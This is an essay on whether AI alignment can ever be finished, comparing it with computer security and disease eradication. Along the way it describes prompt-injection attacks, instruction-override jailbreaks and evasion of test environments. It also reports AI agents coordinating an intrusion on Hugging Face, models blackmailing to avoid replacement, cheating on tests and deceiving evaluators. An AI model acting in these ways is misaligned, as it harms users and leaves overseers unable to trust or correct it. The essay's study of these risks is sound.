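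Whether alignment work ever ends is a separate question, which Gumbau Mezquita (2026) addresses most directly in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He extends Rice's theorem to AI systems that modify themselves. He accepts that people may be able to verify one fixed, finite system, but proves that no algorithm can tell, for every system, whether a safety property that holds now will survive the next modification. He infers that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate.

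That inference is too strong if it applies to every individual system. Suppose a calculator can rewrite itself to compute new functions but can't alter a final step that lets only numbers through. Its behaviour could keep changing forever, but it would only ever output numbers. Gumbau Mezquita rightly treats such restrictions as a sacrifice of generality, but people might gladly accept that to keep an AI from seizing power, provided they could write a final step that prevented it.

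None of the theorems, then, shows that alignment work must continue forever. If developers used only designs they could prove safe, much of the checking could become routine. But they would have to give up some useful systems that nobody could prove safe, and competitors who accepted weaker evidence might overtake them. Competition and ambition, rather than Rice's theorem, create the temptation to move beyond the proven designs, which could keep researchers busy for a very long time.

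## How far does the comparison with computer security hold?

Software makers also choose between designs they can prove safe and designs their customers find more useful. Nearly all of them pick the useful design and employ security staff to deal with the consequences. People who hold the maintenance view often expect AI developers to do the same indefinitely. But security engineers have nearly eliminated some kinds of flaw. Much of their work is also defending against human attackers, and not every alignment task involves one.

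### Why security work continues

*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes an arms race in which attackers and defenders keep beating each other's latest methods. Defenders fall behind if a new attack takes much less effort than a new defence, and in software it usually does. The average professional program has about 15–50 bugs per 1,000 lines of code, and one of them may be enough to let an attacker in.

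Programmers would keep adding flaws even if attackers never learned anything new. Josh Aas explains why in *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026), from the non-profit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG). A program has a finite number of flaws, and each repair removes one. In theory the developers could reach zero, but they probably couldn't know that they had. They would also struggle to stay there, because any change to the program can add a flaw, including a change that repairs another.

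Security engineers rarely aim to eliminate every flaw. *The zero-days are numbered*, an April 2026 post by Firefox maker Mozilla, says the industry had long quietly accepted that this goal was unrealistic. It instead tried to make attacks so expensive that only organisations with practically unlimited budgets could afford them, and even they would hesitate to waste one. NIST sets the same goal for AI guardrails, though Vassilev's theorem doesn't prove that this goal is necessary. A browser can meet this standard while still containing flaws, as long as most attackers can't afford to find and use them.

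### Could AI find every flaw?

AI has made flaws much easier to find. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities for 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to repair the flaws that one Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found.

Some developers think the supply of security flaws could run out. Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws that an early version of the same model found, and Mozilla concluded that "the defects are finite" because the model could find every kind of flaw that human experts can, and found none that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. If it had found new kinds, there would be less reason to think the list had an end. Mozilla also argues that cheap discovery helps defenders more than attackers. An attacker can spend months looking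 for a single flaw, but gains little if the defender has already found it for a few dollars. Mozilla adds in a footnote that people must still be able to understand the code. If AI writes programs that nobody can follow, the difficulty of finding flaws may grow as fast as the tools improve.

Google's figures for its Chrome browser look a little as if the supply of undiscovered security bugs is running down. According to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), versions 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. One flaw that AI found had been in the code for over 13 years. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) lists 370 security fixes in version 151, and Google (2026) lists 327 in version 152. But two releases are too few to establish a trend, and the count depends on how hard people look as well as on how many flaws there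 are.

Clearing the backlog wouldn't end the work. Suppose a program gains 100 new flaws a year, and its developers find and fix half of all the flaws present. The number left at the end of each year settles at 100. If AI lets the developers fix 95% instead, they fix 190 flaws in the first year, and within about three years only five or so are left. But by then they are back to fixing about 100 flaws a year, because the program still gains 100 new ones. The program is much safer, and each repair may take less work, but the number of repairs falls only if programmers add fewer flaws. Google has drawn a similar conclusion and now scans each proposed change as well as the existing code. In May 2026, this stopped more than 20 flaws from reaching users.

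It's also hard to tell when a search has finished. Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can’t just fix all the security bugs*, borrows a comparison with fishing in a murky lake. Somebody who stops catching fish may have emptied the lake, or may have the wrong rod. Ecologists have a method for real lakes that also works, roughly, for flaws. If one search finds *a* flaws, a second finds *b*, and *m* appear in both, the total is about

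$$N \approx \frac{a \times b}{m}$$

If two tools each find 40 flaws and 20 of those appear on both lists, they have found 60 different flaws. The capture-recapture formula estimates the total as 40 × 40 / 20 = 80, so about 20 remain unfound. This assumes that the tools find flaws independently. If both tend to miss the same kind of flaw, the estimate is too low.

*Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two tools for finding flaws in the part of Chrome that runs programs on web pages. Over six months, Google's AI system BigSleep found 45 flaws. Fuzzilli, an older tool that generates huge numbers of test programs and watches for crashes, found 37. The overlap was 25% by direct count but roughly 60% in separate experiments, and these figures would imply very different numbers of undiscovered flaws. On either figure, each tool finds many flaws that the other misses, so one kind of search is unlikely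 to find everything.

Saxe also distinguishes flaws that a tool can find in the code alone from those that depend on what people wanted. For example, a hospital might allow only doctors with US citizenship to read certain records, while its software also lets in nurse practitioners who are citizens. If nobody wrote the rule down, a tool can't find the mistake from the code alone, however intelligent it is. Somebody has to ask the hospital, which may not have decided. Flaws like this resemble alignment problems much more than crashes do, because an AI's developers also have intentions that they haven't fully written down.

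### Closing a whole class of flaw

Security engineers make more lasting progress when they prevent a whole kind of mistake. Memory-safety errors are the best example. A program written in C might reserve space for 100 numbers and then mistakenly write a 101st. C doesn't check for this, so the extra number replaces whatever lies next in memory. An attacker who controls that number can sometimes take over the program.

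According to Williams-King and colleagues, memory-safety errors make up about 70% of the vulnerabilities reported each year, and decades of research on defences for C and C++ had little success. The solution was to use other languages, such as Rust, which rejects most of these errors before the program runs and checks for others while it is running.

Google has used Rust for much of the new code in Android, its operating system for phones. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory-safety errors fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025, for the first time. Their number has also fallen, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 by 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the share didn't shrink just because other flaws became more common. The same article reports that memory-safety errors are 1,000 times rarer per line in Android's Rust code than in its C and C++ code.

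Rust hasn't quite eliminated memory-safety errors. *Rust in Android* describes one that Google caught before release. Older code also remains in use. Most of Chrome is still in C++, and the critical flaws that Google fixed in August 2026 included cases where the program kept using memory it had already released. Engineers know how to prevent this class of flaw, but they haven't finished rewriting the programs that contain it. The rewriting is mostly a matter of labour, and AI can do much of it.

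Another class took less effort to close. In SQL injection, a website builds a command for its database by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, which allows the visitor to write part of the command. In *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse*, Gaynor, a security engineer at Anthropic, describes an old program of a few hundred thousand lines in which every database command had this flaw:

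1. His team didn't review the commands one by one. It wrote a single function that kept the command separate from the visitor's text.
2. It changed every command in the program to use that function, often by automatic search and replace.
3. It added an automatic check that rejected any new code that reached the database in another way.

This removed thousands of flaws in a week or two, and they did not return. The only upkeep left was an automatic check. *Security Mindset*, a post by a security specialist who began work in 2000, gives a rough idea of how far this approach can go. After years of trying to eliminate whole classes of flaw, the specialist found ways to make it impossible for developers to introduce about 80% of flaws in web applications, but the rest still needed attention case by case.

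### A system with a proof

In 2009 a team in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that the code of the operating-system kernel seL4, about 8,700 lines of C, does exactly what its specification requires. The proof took around 20 person-years. It rules out memory-safety errors in that code and any other departure from the specification.

The original proof assumed that the hardware, the start-up code, some hand-written low-level code and the compiler, which translates C into machine instructions, all worked correctly. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler by checking the translated program as well. The hardware assumption caused more trouble, because in 2018 researchers revealed that many processors leak secrets through small differences in timing, which the proof didn't cover. Nobody had found a mistake in the proof, but engineers still had to deal with the leak.

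Saxe gives a simpler example of the same limit. Someone might prove that a program can't reveal secrets as long as the data it receives is safe. If the program downloads data from a trusted website that attackers have taken over, the proof is still correct but no longer applies. Code that doesn't change may need only one proof, but the proof's assumptions need continued checking, as do Dalrymple and colleagues' world models.

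Even without a full proof, developers can get very close to zero flaws if they spend enough money. Williams-King and colleagues cite a 400,000-line NASA program with only 0.01 bugs per 1,000 lines, or four bugs in total. An average program of that size would have 6,000–20,000. NASA spends about $30 million on the program every year, or $75 per line, so this is still maintenance, though very successful maintenance.

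### Why cryptography still needs upkeep

Cryptography ought to be the easiest part of security to finish. An encryption method is a short piece of mathematics that can stay the same for decades, and experts can publish it and study it at leisure. But almost all of the methods people use depend on mathematical problems that nobody has proved to be hard. A public-key system, for instance, lets strangers communicate secretly without first agreeing on a key. Anyone who proved such a system secure without further assumptions would also prove that P differs from NP, which is still an open question. (The one-time pad does have a full proof of secrecy, but it needs a random key as long as everything the users will ever send.)

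Cryptographers therefore trust a method when many capable people have tried to break it and failed. HAWK, a method for signing digital documents designed to withstand quantum computers, had passed two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that effectively halved the strength of its keys. If an attacker previously needed 2<sup>128</sup> steps, 2<sup>64</sup> would now be enough, about 18 billion billion times fewer. Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher had found the attack in 60 hours of the model's work. HAWK's designers withdrew it on 29 July.

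The review process worked, because nobody had yet used HAWK to protect anything. A later discovery was more serious because it concerned methods in use. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had separately led their researchers to weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected methods and said the public faced no immediate threat. They plan to move their own systems to newer standards, which rest on different mathematics, by the first half of 2027 instead of several years later.

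According to the statement, the weaknesses "have always existed". The methods, people's wishes and the surrounding software had stayed the same, but the ability to look for weaknesses had improved. Most arguments for the maintenance view depend on something in the world changing, such as AI designs or human values. Cryptography shows that a solution based on a conjecture can also fail when a more capable mind examines it, even if everything the solution describes stays the same.

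That is awkward for Christiano, who expects to rely on arguments that people have spent some years trying and failing to break. HAWK met roughly that standard. Years of failed attempts by human experts are some evidence of what humans can break, but much weaker evidence of what a superintelligence can. AI reviewers would raise the standard, but they would have to be about as capable as the system they were meant to make safe.

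Cryptographers can also replace a weakened method with one based on different mathematics, but AI developers may be unable to correct a sufficiently capable AI because it might resist retraining.

Claims can be hard to check in both fields. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that a complete attack like the one on HAWK is extremely easy to verify, because anyone can run it against a weaker version and see whether it recovers the keys. Subtler results need a formal proof, and human experts still have to check that the theorem means what it should. Similarly, in alignment, one example of an AI deceiving its developers can settle a question that a long absence of such examples doesn't.

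### The case for treating AI safety as security

Williams-King and colleagues argue that developers who train models to refuse dangerous requests are repeating the history of computer security. When someone finds a wording that gets past the training, the developer trains the model to resist it, but similar wordings still work. From September 2022 to July 2024, one short phrase telling OpenAI's leading models to disregard their instructions was enough to override whatever an application's developer had told them to do.

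Williams-King and colleagues also make comparisons that concern the AI itself. Security analysts often run a suspicious program inside a simulated computer to see what it does, and many malicious programs behave harmlessly when they detect the simulation. A misaligned model could do the same in a safety test. The paper also compares safety training with attempts to add security to the internet after it was built. Developers usually add safety training after pre-training, and it can't cover every input the model can respond to.

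*Security Mindset* describes yearly tests of one organisation's website, in which its author found the same flaw every time. After each test, the developers wrote a more complicated filter to block the latest attack, and the author then found another attack that the filter didn't cover. The real fix was to make the website treat visitors' text as text wherever it appeared. The author admits that the industry needed many examples before anyone understood this fix, and doubts that alignment researchers will get as many, because the first serious failure might kill everyone. The author also considers software security unsolved, though probably several orders of magnitude easier than alignment.

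Neither source really says that the work must go on forever. Williams-King and colleagues are pessimistic about patching and think attackers will keep winning until somebody finds a more principled defence. They want developers to leave this arms race by designing safety in from the start, as programmers did when they moved to safer languages. This is closer to seeing alignment as a problem to solve than the comparison with security might suggest.

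It is uncertain whether anyone can find one. In his 2024 talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini described ten years of work on a much simpler problem. An attacker changes a picture of a cat so slightly that people can't see the difference, and an image classifier becomes 99% sure that it shows guacamole. Researchers had written about 9,000 papers on this, and the best defences had barely improved since 2020. One defence from a leading security conference seemed to withstand the attack in its own paper completely. Carlini changed one character in the attack's code, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 5%.

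This record is discouraging because researchers had the advantages of an exact goal and automatic tests for any defence. Carlini thinks alignment has neither, since nobody can write a formula that identifies every answer that would help somebody build a bomb. He advised alignment researchers to choose a problem that doesn't also require them to solve his.

### Prompt injection

An AI agent that reads web pages or emails faces a version of Carlini's problem. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the AI will read, and the AI follows them as though they came from its user. A job applicant might put invisible text in a CV telling the employer's AI to approve it.

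Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, which engineers have largely eliminated, because in both cases a system treats somebody's data as an instruction. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned against the comparison in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A database has separate places for commands and data, so engineers can make it keep them apart. A language model only predicts what comes next in a sequence of text. Developers can train it to give less weight to some parts of the text, but nothing in its design enforces a separation between instructions and data. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

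Two weeks later, OpenAI reached the same view in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which describes prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to online scams. To find attacks before criminals do, OpenAI trained a model to invent them. The model writes a hidden instruction, tests it on a simulated copy of the browser agent, and uses the results to improve it over several rounds. In one case it planted an email that led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trains the agent to resist the attacks that worked, then repeats the process. It says it aims to keep making attacks harder, as browser makers have done for years.

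These are the clearest official statements of the maintenance view for any part of AI safety. They apply to language models as developers build them now, and might not apply to a new design with separate channels for commands and data. David C also suggests a way to solve part of the problem without fixing the model. He quotes a rule that an AI reading somebody's material should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, an assistant could not send money or delete files while reading email from strangers, even if an email had completely fooled it. Ordinary software can enforce the rule, and engineers know how to test such software. But the rule makes the assistant less useful, since many people want one that reads their email and acts on it.

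### Is a training process an adversary?

All of these examples involve a person who wants the system to fail. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, objects that this makes security a poor guide to the central problem in alignment. In his view, security differs from ordinary engineering because engineers face an opponent who can think. The mathematical rules that govern training don't look for gaps in a developer's plan or invent a new obstacle when the developer removes an old one.

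Pope accepts that a misaligned AI would be an adversary once it existed. But he thinks research should focus on the earlier question of how to train an AI that doesn't exploit flaws in its instructions. He believes researchers have made enormous progress on this, mainly through pre-training. He cites a study in which a language model with little pre-training relied on superficial patterns in its examples, while more pre-training led it to learn the grammatical rules behind them. If he is right, alignment might resemble bridge-building more than computer security, because engineers have to keep inspecting bridges but don't face an opponent that adapts to their designs.

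A critic replied that training may be neutral but is still a search for whatever scores well. The developer's choices of what to reward and which examples to use determine whether the resulting AI is an adversary. If most choices lead to a misaligned AI, the developer needs to think like a security engineer before training starts, because it may be too late afterwards.

Reward hacking can arise without an adversary. If an automatic grader wrongly gives full marks to one answer in a million, somebody answering honestly will almost never come across such an answer. But a training process that tries ten million answers at random has a 99.995% chance of hitting at least one, and it then makes similar answers more likely. The result is the same as if somebody had gone looking for the error.

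Still, a search differs from an enemy in ways that affect whether the work can end. A training process doesn't keep a discovery secret, wait for the best moment to use it or study the repair, as an enemy can. The developer can stop it, examine what it has produced, correct the grader and run it again from the beginning. If each correction removes a kind of error that would otherwise appear in every later run, errors might eventually become rare enough to ignore, much as memory-safety errors have in new Android code. This isn't guaranteed, because stronger models will find errors that weaker ones missed, but developers have a much better chance here than against people who adapt on purpose.

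Pope and his critic disagree mainly about how many ways of training an AI lead to a good result. The history of computer security can't settle this disagreement, because security engineers rarely have to ask whether the software they are writing will turn against them. Experiments on trained models can provide more evidence about it.

### Which alignment tasks have an adversary?

The comparison with security fits some alignment tasks far better than others:

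| Task | Who works against the developer? | What might be finished |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing hostile users | People who try new wordings and share the ones that work | Firm limits on what the system can do for anyone |
| Resisting prompt injection | People who plant instructions in what the AI reads | Rules on privileges that limit the damage |
| Instilling aims | Nobody, unless somebody tampers with the training data | A training method, if it also works on stronger models |
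| Testing for hidden aims | The AI, if it is misaligned and recognises the test | Perhaps a reliable way to read aims from a model's weights |
| Containing a misaligned AI | The AI | Particular escape routes, through verified software for instance |

Making AI resist hostile users involves an adversary by definition. As long as some people want AI to help them commit crimes, some of them will look for ways around its refusals, so developers should plan for this work to continue. Carlsmith's definition of Safety largely excludes this work, because an AI that obeys a criminal hasn't gone rogue.

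Giving models the intended aims matters most for preventing loss of control, and it also faces the least opposition. If developers learned to do it reliably, they would no longer face an adversary in testing and containment either, because a model with the intended aims has no reason to cheat on a test or escape. Until then, developers have to assume that a model might be working against them. The people at Hugging Face who dealt with OpenAI's agents in July 2026 faced an intrusion, regardless of why the agents behaved that way.

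The tasks overlap. An attacker might use prompt injection to make a well-meaning agent copy itself to other computers, and developers who wanted its aims to survive every possible input would face Carlini's problem. They could make the task easier by training the AI to keep its aims in all the situations it is likely to meet, and by using ordinary software to limit what it can do when somebody deceives it. Developers might then finish the training at some point, but someone would still have to maintain the limits against attackers.

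## What counts as success in public health?

A country can be free of a disease and still have to vaccinate every child against it. Public health officials therefore use different words for reducing a disease, getting rid of it in one place and getting rid of it everywhere. Walter Dowdle's *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* (1998) sets out five degrees of success that experts had discussed at a workshop the year before.

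| Term | What it means | Must the work continue? | Dowdle's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Cases, illness or deaths fall to a level that people in the area accept | Yes | Diarrhoeal diseases |
| Elimination of disease | Nobody in a given area falls ill with it | Yes | Tetanus in newborns |
| Elimination of infection | Nobody in a given area catches the germ | Yes | Measles, polio |
| Eradication | Infections fall to zero worldwide and stay there | No | Smallpox |
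| Extinction | The germ no longer exists in nature or in any laboratory | No, because nothing is left to guard against | None |

Officials don't always use these words carefully. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the conclusions of a conference group that disliked the phrase "elimination of the disease as a public health problem", which can describe a disease that people still catch. The group suggested dropping "elimination" and describing degrees of control instead. The word "solved" is confusing in much the same way in alignment, because it can describe a problem that still occurs.

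### Smallpox

Smallpox is the only human disease that people have eradicated. It still infected at least ten million people in 1967, when the World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up its campaign, which cost about $300 million in all. The last natural case occurred in 1977, and WHO declared success in 1980. *Use of ‘eradication’ in HIV cure-related research* lists what made this possible: a vaccine that gave lasting immunity, no animal hosts, symptoms that made patients easy to find, and strong political will. Health workers could look for people with the rash, isolate them and vaccinate the people around them, instead of vaccinating everyone.

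Countries then stopped routine vaccination, but some work remains. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, keep stocks of the virus, and governments store vaccine in case it returns. In 1978 a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox that had escaped from a laboratory in her building. In 2018 Canadian researchers reported making horsepox, a related virus, from DNA ordered by mail, so destroying the stocks would no longer guarantee that nobody could bring smallpox back. Still, guarding two laboratories is far less work than vaccinating every child.

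### Polio

The campaign against polio began in 1988, when the disease paralysed about 350,000 people a year, and aimed to eradicate it by 2000. It has cost more than $20 billion. *Possible Paths to Measles Eradication* notes that the campaign has eradicated two of the three wild types of poliovirus. The remaining one, type 1, still circulates in Afghanistan and Pakistan.

Wild polio cases are no longer falling steadily. WHO's *Polio Global update* (2026) gives 176 cases for 2019, 6 for 2021, 99 for 2024 and 52 for 2025. The total for 2026 is already at least 53, with 42 in Afghanistan by late October (Xinhua, *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases*, 2026) and 11 in Pakistan by 1 December (Herriman, *Pakistan reports 11th polio case of 2026*, 2026).

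Polio is harder to find than smallpox because most people who catch it never know. Only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis, so there is roughly an 8% chance that 500 infections will cause no paralysis. Officials therefore test sewage as well as patients. In October 2025 they found wild poliovirus in Germany, where WHO lists no cases of illness.

The campaign will eventually have to withdraw the oral vaccine, one of its main tools, because it contains a weakened live virus that can spread among unvaccinated children and occasionally regains the ability to paralyse. *Wild Poliovirus Transmission Persists in Afghanistan and Pakistan* (Bukhari, 2026) lists funding gaps and these vaccine-derived outbreaks among the threats to eradication.

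Annual cases of wild polio have fallen by more than 99.9% since 1988, so people already have nearly all the health benefit of eradication. But countries can't yet save money by ending vaccination, because the virus could spread again.

### Measles

Measles spreads so easily that a small lapse in vaccination can undo elimination. One infected person passes it to about 15 others if nobody is immune, though estimates vary. If a share *p* of the population is immune and people mix at random, the average number of new infections per case is

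$$R = 15\,(1-p)$$

With 95% immunity, each case leads to 0.75 new ones on average, so 100 cases shrink to about six after ten rounds of infection. With 90% immunity, each case leads to 1.5 new ones, so 100 cases grow to about 5,800.

The United States eliminated measles in 2000 and kept that status for 26 years. By 2026 vaccination among children starting school had fallen to 92.4%, and the country had over 5,400 cases and 10 deaths that year, according to Contagion Live's *Reports Say US Loses Measles Elimination Status After 26 Years* (2026). On 17 November the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) withdrew the status from the United States, Mexico and Bolivia because the same strain had circulated in each country for at least 12 months (Xinhua's *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status* explains the rule). The Americas as a whole eliminated measles in 2016, lost that status,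 regained it in 2024 and lost it again in 2025.

High average vaccination coverage can also hide gaps. Global Issues' *Measles deaths hit historic low* (2026) reports that nearly half of the world's measles cases in 2025 were in WHO's Southeast Asia region, although 96% of children there had received a first vaccine dose. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that "elimination is not a finish line".

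Outbreaks are also expensive. A 2019 measles outbreak in Washington state cost about $3.4 million, or roughly $47,000 for each of its 72 cases. Measles still killed 72,000 people worldwide in 2025, but that was 91% fewer than in 2000. Public health can save millions of lives without eradicating a disease, as long as the work continues.

### Who compares AI safety with public health?

Several authors have borrowed methods from the study of disease. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) separates a steady background level of AI incidents, which epidemiologists would call endemic, from sudden surges, or epidemics. It also adjusts for how much people use AI. If incidents double while use triples, for example, the rate per use has fallen by a third. Data on use are patchy, which limits the accuracy of the adjustment.

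*Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) proposes using patterns of misalignment across many outputs to judge a single output, as doctors use studies of whole populations to treat one patient. *Model Medicine* (2026) compares the spread of a jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's guardrails, with the spread of an infection, but calls this kind of study largely conceptual.

The economist Sylvain Chassang develops the comparison furthest in *Interactive Alignment* (2026), which likens groups of AI agents to bacteria. Bacteria can pass genes for antibiotic resistance to unrelated bacteria, and agents can similarly pass on tricks and beliefs through shared text and files. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent found a message board that another had started about ten hours earlier. It accepted the other agent's mistaken theory of how evaluators scored their task, then organised hundreds of agents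 to work on the attack. Some agents were more resistant, including one that judged the attack "clearly unethical" and declined to join.

Chassang draws practical lessons from antibiotics. Doses too weak to stop bacteria favour the resistant ones, and agents may similarly learn to get around weak safeguards. A laboratory that runs risky experiments behind poor security therefore endangers everyone else. Just as doctors hold some antibiotics in reserve, developers could keep some of their most capable models out of general use, so that other agents cannot adapt to the models that monitor them. This advice fits the maintenance view because it aims to control a problem that keeps adapting.

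### Could anyone eradicate misalignment?

These comparisons are mostly about watching for misbehaviour and containing it, and they don't settle whether the work could end. Dowdle gives three main signs that people could eradicate a disease: there is an effective way to stop it spreading, a practical test can find infections before they spread, and the germ depends on humans and lives in no other animals. He adds that a campaign needs political commitment from beginning to end. In 1993, an international task force assessed more than 80 diseases and judged only six eradicable.

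Dowdle wrote these criteria for germs, so they apply to alignment only by analogy. Eradicating misalignment would mean that no AI system anywhere was likely to go rogue and developers could safely stop taking precautions. Carlsmith's definition of solving alignment doesn't require success to last, so it is closer to eliminating measles in one country. His concept of permanent safety resembles eradication, unless it depends on enforcing a halt to developing more capable AI.

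Post-training gives developers a partly effective intervention, though it may fail on far more capable models. Further training can also undo its effects. Anyone who can download a model's weights can do this, and a fairly small amount of training can remove the model's refusals.

Competition might erode alignment without anyone intending it. In a simulation by Chassang, AI agents run 100 farms that grow hops and barley and trade with each other to make beer. Each agent chooses how much beer to give to humans and how much to spend on expansion. It follows a short written constitution, which it revises after every round, and farms that expand pass their constitutions on. In the simplest version, every agent starts with a rule to give humans at least half its beer, but selfish rules soon take over. Constitutions that also restrict trade with selfish partners last longer. Under the best of these,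 humans received 33% of the beer over the whole run, though their share was still declining.

The simulation randomly changes the constitutions, rewards expansion and gives humans no way to intervene. It is therefore good evidence that alignment can erode under these conditions, but weak evidence that it will erode in systems people can still retrain.

The lack of a reliable test is a more serious obstacle. A misaligned model that misbehaved in one task out of 200 would have an 8% chance of passing 500 independent tests. Polio paralyses about one in 200 of the people it infects, so there is the same chance that 500 infections would paralyse nobody. Developers could run more tests, but a model that recognised them might pass any number. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that training a system against a monitor could lead it to hide bad behaviour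 rather than stop it.

Testing for malaria is partly similar to testing AI models for misalignment. The most common rapid test detects one protein, and some malaria parasites have lost the gene for it. Doctors who rely on the test may leave these infections untreated, which gives the parasites an advantage without any plan to deceive. Health officials can switch to a test for a different protein once they notice the problem. AI developers could also use several kinds of test, but they would need at least one that a misaligned model couldn't learn to pass.

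Other eradication campaigns have failed because animals also carry the disease. Monkeys carry yellow fever, so vaccinating people can't remove it from the forest. The counterpart in AI is a system that nobody has made safe, such as a downloaded model on a private computer or a new one from a reckless developer. Dowdle thinks a disease with animal hosts could still be eradicated if people had effective tools to use against it in those hosts. Governments might be able to control unsafe systems among the most capable AI if training them continued to need very large data centres, but old models and cheap copies would be much harder to reach.

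Misalignment also arises differently from smallpox. Every case of smallpox came from an earlier one, so stopping transmission ended the disease. An AI can become misaligned through reward hacking or goal misgeneralization during its own training, even if no other misaligned AI exists.

Tetanus is a better comparison in this respect. The bacteria live in soil and can infect a newborn through an unclean cut to the umbilical cord, so the disease doesn't need to spread from person to person. Vaccinating mothers and keeping births clean reduced newborn tetanus deaths from about 787,000 in 1988 to about 25,000 in 2018. Health workers have to protect each new generation, but they can keep using the same vaccine. If alignment turned out like this, developers would always have to apply the method, but the research could largely stop.

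Political support might be the hardest thing to sustain. The United States and the Soviet Union both backed the smallpox campaign during the Cold War, an encouraging sign that rivals can cooperate when both benefit. But an AI developer with a high alignment tax might fall behind its competitors, whereas a country doesn't fall behind others by vaccinating its children. Success can also weaken support. Parents who have never seen measles may worry more about the vaccine than the disease, and a company that has avoided serious accidents for ten years may wonder why it still pays for so many precautions.

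### Where the comparison fails

A capable AI could behave well during inspections and badly afterwards, or work out a way around a safeguard before encountering it. Pathogens can't plan like this, although natural selection can make them resistant to drugs. Chassang accepts that the comparison with bacteria fails here and turns to insurgents, who do plan and often hide among a larger population. Governments fight them partly by winning the trust of civilians who can report them. Chassang suggests training AI agents to recognise misbehaviour in other agents and explain it to people. This could help if most agents were trustworthy, but not if they shared the same hidden flaw.

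Most outbreaks also leave time to respond. Smallpox usually took one to two weeks to cause symptoms, and vaccination within a few days of exposure could still prevent the disease. A country loses its measles elimination status only after a year of continuous spread. Canada lost its status in 2025 but has since stopped the outbreak responsible, according to 7 News Belize's *PAHO Revokes Measles-Elimination Status for US, Mexico, and Bolivia Amid Regional Surge* (2026). By contrast, AI agents on a shared message board can exchange a new method of attack within hours, and people who had permanently lost control to AI could not restart their efforts to contain it. A level of control that works well for measles might therefore be far too weak for the worst alignment failures.

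AI developers have one large advantage over health workers. A company that finds a flaw in a model can correct it once and replace every copy on its own computers, though not the copies other people have downloaded. Health workers have to reach each child and persuade parents. Xinhua's *Pakistan confirms 5th polio case of 2026* reports that Pakistan ran four big vaccination campaigns in 2026 to protect more than 45 million children.

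The bacteria that cause tetanus have also changed very little since doctors began vaccinating against them, so the same kind of vaccine has worked for about a century. AI developers release more capable models several times a year, so a safety method that worked on one generation may not work on the next.

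## Does alignment work carry over from one model to the next?

Developers have released enough generations of language models to compare them. If people are solving alignment, each generation should need less new alignment work than the last, because methods that fixed earlier models should also fix later ones. If alignment needs maintenance, old failures should return, or new ones appear, when developers change how they train models. There have been good examples of both patterns since early 2025.

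A new generation of models often starts from a freshly pre-trained network, which doesn't inherit its predecessor's good behaviour. The training examples, reward rules and tests that produced that behaviour can carry over. If they worked on every later model without changes, developers would need to apply them again but not redesign them, as with the tetanus vaccine.

### Anthropic's falling scores

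The models of early 2025 worried Jan Leike. In *Alignment is not solved* he recalls that Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on programming tests, that OpenAI's o1 often deceived people in evaluations, and that its o3 lied a lot. Most models of the time would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being replaced. Developers were also rapidly increasing their use of reinforcement learning, which some researchers expected to make models more deceptive. Leike wrote an internal memo at Anthropic about his concerns, but by January 2026 he thought it had aged badly.

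His main evidence comes from automated auditing, in which language models do most of the testing:

1. A researcher gives an auditing agent a scenario to investigate. The model under test might be working as a shopping assistant on the dark web, for example, or facing shutdown unless it harms somebody.
2. The auditing agent tries to get the model to misbehave.
3. A separate model, the judge, reads the record and scores the behaviour.

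Leike calls this a very imperfect measure of alignment, but the best so far. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Sonnet 4.5, released on 29 September, scored much better, and Opus 4.5, released on 24 November, scored better still. He put OpenAI's GPT-5.2 about level with Opus 4.5.

The clearest improvement was in agentic misalignment, where an AI agent does something harmful, such as blackmail, to protect itself or its goal. Anthropic's researchers made some examples for supervised fine-tuning, prompts for reinforcement learning, and artificial data to train the model that assigns rewards. Agentic misalignment fell to essentially zero with Sonnet 4.5 and was still at that level when Leike wrote. He concludes that simple measures can steer models very effectively.

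This is the best evidence that alignment work carries over, because the failure didn't return in the more capable Opus 4.5. But audit scores don't measure how much work went into aligning each model. Anthropic might have reused a method that kept working, or its staff might have worked just as hard on each model.

The scores would also be weak evidence of alignment if the models behaved well only because they recognised the tests. Anthropic's researchers checked for this with white-box methods, which use a model's internal activity as well as its output. While preparing Opus 4.5, they found that some training data had made the model much more aware of tests, and they removed that data. The final model was less aware of tests and less misaligned. If awareness had been the main reason for the good scores, reducing it should have made the scores worse. Leike therefore thinks it played a fairly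 minor part, though he can't speak for other companies' models. The argument is good if the white-box methods detect most of the awareness.

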